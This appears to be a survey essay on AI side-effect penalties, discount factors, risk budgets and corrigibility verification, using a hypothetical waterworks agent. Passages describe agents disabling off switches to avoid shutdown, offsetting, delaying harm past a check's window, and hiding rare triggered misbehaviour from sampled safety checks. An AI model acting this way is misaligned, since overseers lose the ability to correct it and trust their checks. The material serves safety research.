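Stephen Fowler proposes a continuous check in the forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*. The problem, which comes from Yudkowsky, is to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything weird or disruptive. Fowler would require the predicted entropy production of the local region to stay within a margin δ of what it would be if the AI didn't act:

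$$\left|\sigma_{\text{agent}}(t) - \sigma_{\text{no action}}(t)\right| \le \delta \quad \text{at every moment } t.$$

Entropy production, σ, is roughly the rate at which a process gives off waste heat, divided by the temperature of the surroundings. Fowler conjectures that useful work needs far less of it than an existential disaster does. The limit also applies before year 50, so an AI that took over a region and later restored it would probably break it twice.

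A limit per second still misses slow accumulation. At ordinary temperatures, a margin of 1 watt per kelvin allows about 300 watts of extra heat, which is enough to run a small drill and adds up to about 130 megawatt-hours over 50 years. The agent could also make room for a larger machine by switching off someone else's, because the limit applies only to the region's total. The limit would entirely miss a harm that starts in the region and grows outside it. The amount of heat also doesn't reflect how much a change matters to people. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts, or a third of a watt per kelvin, so someone's death could fall well within the margin.

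Measuring the region's actual heat output may be feasible, but nobody can measure the world without the agent. A commenter objects that chaos is the main challenge for any such comparison and would abandon counterfactuals altogether. Fowler replies that the AI needs only a reasonably accurate approximation. He admits that someone could construct environments in which the calculation leads to arbitrarily bad behaviour, but says this is true of every proposal for safe AI.

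His reply is plausible for a total like heat, which is easier to predict than the path of each air molecule. But the error has to be smaller than δ. A city that gives off a gigawatt of heat produces about 3.3 million watts per kelvin, so a forecast that is 1% off is wrong by about 33,000 watts per kelvin, which would make a margin of 1 meaningless. The errors partly cancel if the agent uses the same weather and habits in both forecasts, though the two simulated cities become less alike over time. Fowler's rule therefore seems more practical for a laboratory bench than for a waterworks.

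*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the comparison at each action instead of each second. An action counts as having side effects if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities for the next state of external systems specified in the contract, and if the agent can't freely reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. Payments, emails, database writes and code deployments are examples. The test requires a forecast of only one step, so it flags an email when the agent sends it, without predicting what the recipient will do next month. Estimating how large the side effects will become still requires a longer forecast.

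### Short windows and long ones

A short window gives the agent a reason to delay harm. If a cheap schedule will damage the dam anyway, and the agent can choose whether the damage appears in year 9 or year 11, a ten-year window favours year 11. Safety tests have the same weakness. Osogami (2025) warns in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that an agent may act harmlessly until a predetermined date, by which time people will already have deployed it.

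Small physical differences between the worlds with and without the agent compound over time, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, so a longer window includes changes that nobody can trace to the agent. Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes filters out most of these changes, as with the voter's breakfast. But a real effect can also become hard to distinguish from background changes, as the dam's effect does in the table.

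A long measurement window can hide a short-lived effect, but it makes a continuing one easier to detect. Suppose the city has four water shortages a year on average, with random variation of about two either way. If an agent causes ten extra shortages in its first year, they stand out clearly in a one-year count because they are five times the normal variation. In a 25-year count, the normal variation is about ten, so the same ten shortages are hard to distinguish from chance. If an agent instead causes one extra shortage every year, its effect is almost undetectable after one year. After 25 years it has caused 25 extra shortages, which is two and a half times the normal variation. A designer worried about both kinds of effect could combine a one-year count with a 25-year count.

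The two problems also occur in today's software agents that work for minutes, hours or days. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how small early errors can cascade into severe failures, with harm that appears late and is hard to attribute. It lists checkpoints, risk budgets and frequent replanning as remedies, but notes that the added monitoring may conflict with the need for speed and efficiency. An agent can also take unnecessary risks and still finish its task successfully, and a test based only on the final result won't penalize those risks.

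### Limits on the agent itself

Some proposals limit how far ahead the agent looks or how much it may do. These limits don't restrict how long its effects last, though they are easy to confuse with a measurement window.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical design that would take far too much computation to build. BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only its reward in the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give no reward. Whatever happens outside comes too late to affect the reward, so BoMAI has no incentive to seek power there.

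The proof covers only the long run. It assumes that world models in which outside events can affect the current reward need more memory than an accurate model. Under this assumption, BoMAI will probably stop using such models eventually if the penalty on memory is strong enough. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the period before that.

The operator can still carry BoMAI's answers out of the room. Suppose someone asks it for a cheap pumping timetable and the city uses the result for 30 years. BoMAI gains nothing from either ruining or protecting the dam in year 20. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that its answers will be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. They also consider that it might threaten outside damage to extort a reward, but they don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the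 operator can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This defence against open threats doesn't work if the timetable has a flaw that nobody has noticed.

Osogami proposes a cap on the number of actions an agent may take without human involvement. Measures of side effects usually require someone to observe the state of the environment, which he considers impractical outside simple settings such as grid worlds, but actions are easier to count. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk from any normal starting state of the world. An agent that reached the cap would stop or consult a human.

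Osogami concedes that the length of a sequence doesn't directly measure its risk. Which actions should count is also unsettled. A designer might leave out internal reasoning and count only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software. When agents pass work to one another, he would count their actions together, but he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

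The cap on actions doesn't correspond to any fixed period, since a thousand actions might take a second or a decade. A single action can also start something that continues indefinitely. For example, the waterworks agent might use one action to schedule the pumps to run every night, and they would keep running after the agent had reached its cap and shut down.

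## Discount factors as hidden measurement windows

A designer can set a measurement window through the discount factor, without naming a date. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards are usually discounted by a factor γ, so a reward n steps away has a weight of γⁿ. Side-effect penalties for such agents are discounted the same way, so γ determines how long a side effect matters. The baseline also determines when a change stops counting as the agent's doing.

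### How far a discount factor reaches

The weights of all steps from now on add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Those from step n onwards add up to γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is a share γⁿ of the total. If the designer treats a share ε as negligible, the effective horizon is the n at which γⁿ = ε:

$$n = \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log \gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.996 and ε = 1%, this gives 1,149 steps. If the waterworks agent acts once an hour, its effective horizon is about 48 days. If it acts once a day, the horizon is a little over three years, and a dam failure 30 years away weighs less than 10⁻¹⁹ times as much as one today. With daily actions, a 50-year horizon requires a γ of about 0.99975, which is only slightly larger but gives the dam's later life real weight.

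*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) discusses the choice of discount factor γ for an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. Hutter writes that "every damping introduces a time scale." For γ, that scale is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 steps when γ = 0.996. He notes that it is arbitrary unless γ has a natural meaning as the agent's chance of surviving each step.

As an alternative, he considers letting the weights fall as a power of the agent's age, so its horizon grows as it gets older. He compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. This seems backwards for side effects, because the agent would be most short-sighted when it was new and nobody had experience with it.

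Dropping the discount causes other problems. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l days of work, and gets a reward only for holidays. With a lifetime of 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. With an endless lifetime, it can always gain more by working a little longer first, so it never rests and never gets a reward. Averaging over an endless future doesn't help, since no finite stretch of time changes the average. An agent judged by that average could leave the city without water for a century without penalty, provided the supply then recovered.

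### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure side effects by the situations that the agent could still bring about afterwards. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y under the policy π, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for reachability. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

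$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big).$$

This penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states, ignoring any gains. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty.

The discount makes nearby states count far more than distant ones. Suppose one action moves a state from one step away to two. With γᵣ = 0.99, its reachability falls by 0.0099. Another action permanently destroys a state that would have taken 1,000 steps to reach, which reduces reachability by only 0.00004. The one-step delay therefore counts about 230 times as much as the permanent loss. Setting γᵣ to 1 fixes this, because the measure then depends only on whether the agent can ever reach a state. But delays are then not penalized, however long they are.

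Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

Their tests, like the others in this line of work from 2018 to 2022, used gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

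In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because once the sushi is eaten, the world can't return to that state. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference. The agent didn't interfere under either inaction baseline, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

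The vase test has the same belt, but a vase falls off the end and breaks unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward of 50. With the inaction baseline and γᵣ = 0.99, the agent removed the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counts as a deviation at every later step. Over an endless run, the penalty for a constant deviation d adds up to d/(1 − γ), or 250 times d if γ is 0.996, so the agent gains a lot by undoing the deviation. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, and no version of the penalty led to offsetting under that baseline.

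Changing γᵣ from 0.99 to 1 also stopped the offsetting, even with the inaction baseline, so the vase survived. The agent could still put the vase back, so no state had become unreachable and the agent had no penalty to undo.

These results show what each design can do when well tuned. For every test, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true wishes, but a designer in the real world wouldn't have that measure.

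The stepwise baseline has its own weakness with slow damage. Suppose the waterworks agent raises the dam's hazard by 1% of its current value every day. Each day's hazard is then 1.01 times what it would have been if the agent had done nothing that day, well under the limit of κ = 2. But the hazard doubles after 70 days, and after a year it is about 38 times its original value. A penalty method would at least add up the daily penalties, but a ratio bound that resets its baseline each day would never stop the agent.

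### Attainable utility and the off switch

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. It then penalizes any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

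Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The agent maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The goals can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 random reward functions, and in one test five were enough. They say this works because very different goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals can probably also pursue the one people really wanted.

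Time enters through the discount factor γ in each Q. Turner and colleagues varied γ and found that low values made the agent reluctant to move, since each step changed which rewards were close by. In the test with a crate, the best value was about 0.996. Performance fell closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn Q. Their effective horizon of 1,149 steps was therefore set by what the agent could learn and is unrelated to how long damage lasts.

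The penalty counts gains as well as losses because of the off switch. An agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. But the one-step comparison almost misses this gain. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is on. Turner and colleagues calculate:

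- If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − γ).
- If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, and they put the value of this at γ/(1 − γ).
- The difference is 1, whatever the value of γ.

The charge may even be 0. The agent is still on while it waits, so by the stated definition it should earn 1 during that step too, and waiting would then also be worth 1/(1 − γ).

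The designer wants to compare against the shutdown that would really have followed. A shut-down agent collects nothing, so the penalty becomes 1/(1 − γ), or 250 for γ = 0.996. This is also Hutter's time scale. The measure therefore penalizes escaping shutdown forever as much as 250 undiscounted steps of being on. Choosing γ = 0.99 would reduce that to 100.

### Simulating what happens next

The one-step comparison fails because it assumes that after doing nothing once, the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal, including by disabling the switch. An inaction rollout instead simulates the agent continuing to do nothing, once after the action under consideration and once after initially doing nothing. In the off-switch case, the agent is still on at the end of the first simulation but shut down at the end of the second, so it is penalized for disabling the switch.

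Turner and colleagues ran their simulations up to step 9 and compared the two results only at that step, which can miss effects that appear later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole simulated future, weighting step k by (1 − γ)γᵏ. If a vase breaks n steps after the action and stays broken, the penalty is roughly γⁿ of its full value. With γ = 0.99, a delay of two steps leaves 98% of the penalty, and a delay of 458 steps leaves 1%.

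Turner and colleagues tested their method and several variants in five gridworlds. The agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. To pass the off-switch test, it had to leave the switch alone, which meant failing at its task.

| Design | Baseline | Changes that count | Tests failed |
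| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | None | None | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability | Inaction since the start | Losses | Off switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, full version with rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
| Same, but with a one-step comparison | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Off switch |
| Same, but losses only | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Off switch |
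| Same, but a different baseline | Inaction since the start | Gains and losses | Vase |
| Same, but a different baseline | Starting state | Gains and losses | Off switch, pallet |

The table is good evidence that the baseline and the rollouts matter. It provides little evidence about the length of the window, because every episode ended within 20 steps. With γ = 0.996, step 20 still has 92% of the weight of the first step, and no harm could appear later.

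Rollouts require more computation and a model that predicts what happens if the agent does nothing. In these tests, the model was perfect. Krakovna and colleagues' shortcut for averaging over the whole future works only in deterministic environments, so they couldn't apply it to the off-switch test.

A harder problem is that the simulated inaction can itself be strange or dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent can jump, but the rollout doesn't let it prepare to land. The waterworks agent would have the same problem if it opened a valve to fill a tank. The simulated agent never closes the valve, so the real one is penalized for a flood it was going to prevent. Once the valve is open, the flood also follows from doing nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty if it actually leaves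 the valve open.

A baseline of doing nothing can also excuse harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped steering, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues say that finding safe baselines for such continuous control is an unsolved problem. For the rollouts, they suggest simulating the agent's actual policy. That would solve the problem with the valve, but the agent would have to predict its own later behaviour while still learning how to behave.

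### The future-task method

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else from the same environment. In its model, the current task ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, and an unknown new task begins. The discount factor γ therefore sets the average wait for the new task, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

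Each possible future task i is to reach a certain goal state. The agent gets an extra reward for being able to do these tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right].$$

F(i) is the probability of task i, and N is the number of steps needed to reach its goal from the current state s or the baseline state s′. D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Because the formula uses the larger of the two N values, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been under the baseline, so it has no reason to save the sushi for a future task that involves it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, this removes every incentive to interfere, and that the incentives match those of relative reachability.

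The proof doesn't cover chance events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to interfere when the person would knock over the vase, and not to break it the other 90% of the time. A ratio bound on the probability of a broken vase wouldn't guarantee this. The agent could stop the person every time and then break the vase in 10% of cases, and the ratio would still be 1.

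The method returns to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door again. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world in which the agent never left, so a broken vase would keep adding to the penalty and the agent closes the door.

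This also brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the belt. The proposed remedy is to reward the agent for every step the vase is safe, rather than for rescuing it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore side effects of finishing the task. They add that some tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown.

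In the gridworld tests, the exact version of the method caused no side effects and no interference, while an agent without the baseline always took the sushi. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, a small neural network that approximated the method caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without any penalty. The network also made mistakes that the exact version did not, such as breaking the vase in 12% of episodes in a simpler room.

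### When people reveal the objective later

The future-task method suggests that a discount factor could follow from a fact about people, namely how soon they will want something else. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work this out for an agent that doesn't know its true objective. At every step, people reveal the objective with a fixed probability p. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

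$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄ is the average reward over all the objectives that people might have in mind. V*ᵣ(s, γ), with R as the revealed objective, is the most that the agent could collect from state s once it knew what to do. Relative to the immediate reward, future options have a weight of p/(1 − p).

| Average wait | p | Weight of future options | Discount factor before the reveal, if γ = 0.996 | Effective horizon before the reveal (ε = 1%) |
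| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.986 | 328 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.896 | 42 steps |

The sooner people are likely to speak, the more the agent should keep its options open. If they will never speak, the best it can do is maximize the average reward.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two of the earlier gridworlds by comparing an agent that used attainable utility preservation with one that had no penalty. They scored both on 1,000 random "true" objectives. In the crate test, the penalized agent did better on 780 of them. In the test with the person, it did better on only 493, about half, though its average score was slightly higher. They don't know why the two tests differ. They also revealed the objective at step 10 every time, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a fixed probability p.

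The result only partly justifies a measurement window. It gives a designer who knows only the average wait a principled reason to set p to 1 divided by that wait, because this choice assumes the least about the timing. But the timing assumption doesn't fit a city that reviews its waterworks every January, and it rules out people stepping in sooner because something has gone wrong. The result also assumes that the agent can't stop people from revealing the objective, although an agent that values its own options may have a motive to try.

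The probability p determines how long the agent acts on a guess, but the γ inside V* still determines how long damage matters. If γ is 0.996 per day, a dam failure in 30 years has almost no weight, even if people reveal tomorrow that they care about the dam. The designer has to choose that γ on other grounds, such as how long the dam should last. A discounted constraint would need the same choice.

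The result doesn't justify a baseline either. Turner and colleagues can rewrite the formula as a penalty for having fewer options than under inaction, which looks much like the earlier methods. But the inaction term is the same whatever the agent does, so it never changes which policy is best. The agent would behave the same way with any other baseline policy, or with no baseline at all.

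## Why small risks defeat guarantees with no end date

A designer who doesn't want to pick a discount factor or an end date could ask for safety in every future year, with equal weight on each. This is impossible for the dam. At the baseline hazard of 1% a year, its chance of still standing after t years is 0.99ᵗ, which is 90% after ten years and 60.5% after fifty. By year 69, the dam is more likely to have failed than not.

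A 99% guarantee against failure therefore lasts one year, even if the agent does nothing. A stronger dam, with a hazard of 0.01% a year, only extends the guarantee to 100 years. If every policy leaves some minimum yearly hazard, however small, no policy can offer the guarantee forever. The agent could remove the hazard by draining the reservoir and demolishing the dam, but that would be an enormous side effect.

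The ratio bound doesn't have this problem, because an agent that does nothing has a ratio of 1 at every date. If the agent acts, the result depends on which probabilities the designer compares.

### Sharing out a fixed amount of risk

Control engineers call an absolute guarantee of this kind a joint chance constraint. It requires a probability of at least 1 − ε that the system never leaves its safe limits. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) studies the case with no last step. It adds up the chance that the first violation comes at step 1, at step 2, and so on. Only one violation can be the first, so the total is exactly the chance that the system ever leaves its limits. The paper concludes that a guarantee is possible only if these chances fall to zero fast enough.

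How fast is enough? The dam's chance of first failing in year t is 1% × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, which shrinks exponentially, yet the total is still 100%. The chances shrink only because the dam is less and less likely to be there to fail. It is easier to see what a guarantee requires from the hazards themselves. If hₜ is the hazard in year t, then

$$1 - \sum_t h_t \;\le\; P(\text{never fails}) = \prod_t (1-h_t) \;\le\; e^{-\sum_t h_t}.$$

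If the hazards have an infinite sum, the dam is certain to fail eventually. If they add up to 1% or less, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing. A sum above about 1.005% puts that chance below 99%.

A designer can therefore treat risk as a budget. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits this idea to Ono and Williams, and compares it to dividing a limited resource. With an end date, the simplest way is to divide the budget evenly, as *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) does for part of its risk. A budget of 1% over 50 years allows 0.02% a year. Without an end date, an even share would be zero, so later years have to get less than earlier ones. One way is to make the share for year t proportional to 1/t². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, year t may use 1% × 6/(π²t²).

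| Year | Risk allowed, even split over 50 years | Risk allowed, in proportion to 1/t² | Certainty required for that year under 1/t² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.61% | 99.39% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.0061% | 99.994% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.00024% | 99.9998% |
| 100 | No guarantee | 0.00006% | 99.99994% |

Any other division also has to push the required certainty towards 100%, but shrinking risks aren't always enough. If the hazard in year t were 1% divided by t, the sum would still be infinite and the dam would still be certain to fail eventually, although the chance of failure would take roughly 10³⁰ years to reach one half. Eventual failure would then have no practical importance, whereas with a constant 1% hazard it matters within a human lifetime.

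The 1/t² schedule requires the dam to become a hundred times safer within ten years, but real dams deteriorate as they age. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) describes two possibilities for a system that faces the same kind of random disturbance at every step: either there is a safe region that it never leaves once inside, or its chance of staying safe forever is zero. Gaussian noise added at every step leads to the second outcome because the noise has no maximum size. Work on guarantees with no end date therefore often assumes bounded disturbances, as *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) does.

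Cordiano and colleagues show that bounded disturbances aren't strictly necessary. In their example, a system's disturbances die away as it settles, so the chance of a violation at each step shrinks at least exponentially, and these chances add up to a finite total. This doesn't help the waterworks, because storms will keep coming.

Even with an end date, a common method of proof gives weaker guarantees as the horizon gets longer. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the lower bound 1 − (η + βH) on the chance of staying safe over H steps, where η limits the risk at the start and β limits how much it can grow per step. In the simplest version for the dam, η is 0 and β is 1%. The bound then guarantees at least a 50% chance of survival after 50 years, when the true chance is 60.5%. After 100 years it guarantees nothing, although the true chance is 37%.

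The certainties in the table are about whether the dam fails, while the required certainty c(t) is about whether the ratio bound holds. So c(t) need not follow the table's schedule and may even decrease over time.

### Three ratios for one dam

Suppose the agent's schedule raises the dam's annual hazard from 1% to 1.2%. A designer could compare the chance that the dam has failed by a given year, the chance that it has survived until then, or the hazard in that year alone.

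| Year | Failed by then, baseline | Failed by then, with the agent | Ratio for failure | Ratio for survival | Ratio for that year's hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.20 | 0.998 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 11.4% | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 45.3% | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 70.1% | 1.11 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1.004 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

The ratio for failure drifts back towards 1 even though this agent never stops raising the hazard. The same happened with the earlier schedule that raised the hazard to 10% for a single year. By year 500 the harm has almost disappeared from the measure, although the agent has cut the dam's expected life from 100 years to 83.

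The ratio for survival has the opposite weakness. It barely moves in the first year, even though the hazard has risen by a fifth, but it keeps falling and drops below one half in year 343, which breaks a bound of κ = 2. By then, the dam would have only a 3% chance of still standing under the baseline.

Even when both events are listed, a single check can miss the problem. With κ = 1.15, the ratio for failure is within the limit from year 48 onwards, and the ratio for survival is within it until year 69. The schedule therefore passes a check made between those years, though it would fail one in year 10 or year 100. A limit on the difference between the probabilities is most sensitive around year 91, when the difference peaks at 6.7 percentage points. The difference is only 0.2 points in year 1 and falls back to 0.4 by year 500.

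The hazard ratio is 1.2 every year, so it would always exceed the limit κ = 1.15. But it doesn't reflect what happened in earlier years. In the schedule with a single bad year, the hazard ratio is 10 in year 1 and exactly 1 in year 2, even though the survival ratio stays at 0.91 from then on.

For an event like this, the ratio for failure is most useful while failure is still rare under the baseline, which for the dam means the first decade or two. Over a century or more, the ratio for survival shows more of the harm. The ratio of hazards works over any length of time if someone checks it every year.

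### Yearly ratios multiply

Small changes can compound even if they are checked every year. Suppose each year's outcome, given what happened in earlier years, can be up to 1.1 times as likely as under the baseline. Then a sequence of 50 yearly outcomes can be up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely.

Suppose the river below the dam floods on average one year in eleven, a wetland depends on the floods, and the agent prevents all of them. The chance of a year without a flood rises from 10/11 to 1, a ratio of 1.1. The chance of 50 such years in a row rises from 0.85% to 100%. The agent would break a lower limit on the chance of a flood in the first year, but a designer who had dropped that limit because floods are bad would miss the change.

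The factor of 117 can also apply to an event too unlikely to matter. If the agent raises the yearly chance of a water shortage from 10% to 11%, then 50 shortages in a row become 117 times as likely, but their probability is still only about 10⁻⁴⁸. The product of the yearly ratios is an upper bound on how much more likely a history can become, and for most histories the increase will be far smaller.

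To keep every 50-year history within κ = 2, the designer could limit each year's ratio to 2^(1/50), or about 1.014. Seven years at a ratio of 1.1 would multiply to about 1.95, nearly the whole limit. With no end date, the yearly limits have to shrink towards 1, just as the yearly risks had to shrink towards zero. For example, dividing the logarithm of κ among the years in proportion to 1/t², where t is the year number, allows a ratio of 1.52 in year 1 but only 1.004 in year 10. A quantilizer that makes a new choice every year has the same problem, because its factor of 1/q also multiplies from year to year.

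### Whether a program will ever misbehave

The dam's chance of eventually failing is easy to compute, and it is 100%. But with an arbitrary computer program, it may be impossible to find out whether a failure will ever happen.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers an agent that was designed to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. An attacker then rewrites the agent. Nayebi proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the rewritten agent will ever violate corrigibility, even given its complete code and a complete description of its environment.

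The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P in the background, takes one forbidden action if P stops, and otherwise does nothing. The checker would classify this agent as unsafe exactly when P stops. It would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

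*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe will stay closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians haven't settled. An observer who sees the safe open has proof of a violation, but can't prove that it will stay closed just by watching it.

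Nayebi's theorem assumes that the agent may be any program, with unlimited time and memory, and that the checker must always finish with the right answer. The theorem still applies if we tolerate a small chance of misbehaviour. If P is an ordinary program with no randomness, the agent in the proof will violate the rule with a probability of 0% or 100%, so even a rough estimate would reveal whether P stops. Giving the checker stronger tools doesn't help if the agents can use them too. Nayebi extends the theorem to checkers that can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions ordinary programs can't.

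Despite the theorem, some agents can be checked. A program that prints zero and stops is obviously safe, and designers can restrict themselves to programs they know how to verify. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. This is only partly reassuring for Nayebi's scenario, in which an attacker wrote the code. Nayebi treats the theorem as a simple consequence of known results. In his post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he says it "might be folklore" that he couldn't find written down.

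### What a check with an end date covers

Nayebi also proposes a check that covers only the next H steps. The inspector simulates the agent in its environment many times and records how often it violates corrigibility. Random noise in the results protects private information, such as the model's weights. If H isn't too large compared with the length of the code, the check takes polynomial time, meaning the work doesn't grow exponentially.

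Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero chance of a violation within H steps, but his check passes any agent whose estimated chance is below 25%, so an agent with a 10% chance would probably pass. More simulations and a lower threshold would help, but sampling can't establish that a chance is zero. For example, an agent might draw 40 random bits and misbehave only if they match a hidden code. The chance of a match is about one in a trillion, so the misbehavior would almost certainly not appear in a million simulations.

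An exact answer can require far more work. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that safety becomes decidable once an agent's context, values and running time have limits. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and researchers believe no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must, for some programs, take about as long as running all T steps.

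Like any short window, the check also misses harm that the agent delays until step H + 1. Its result depends on the simulated environment too. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a simulation without the other agents could miss the danger.

A separate theorem of Nayebi's covers agents that nobody has hacked. It limits the chance that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible during T rounds. If the agent has learned its goals perfectly and plans perfectly, the limit is zero for any T. With small errors, the limit is proportional to

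$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

The later terms are larger because the agent discounts the future. A late violation reduces its discounted reward only slightly, so a nearly optimal agent has less reason to avoid one. Unless the designer also clips the rewards, the proof requires the discount factor γ to be below 1/2. With γ that low, the limit more than doubles with each round. After 20 rounds it is over a million times its value for one round, and it no longer guarantees anything once it passes 100%.

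Nayebi's practical advice is to repeat short checks. Each new check can account for changes in the agent, but the risks that the checks miss accumulate like the dam's hazard. If the waterworks agent completes 3,000 simulated weeks without a violation, the city can be 95% confident that the agent's weekly risk is below about 0.1%. But a weekly risk of 0.1% would make a violation 93% likely within 50 years.

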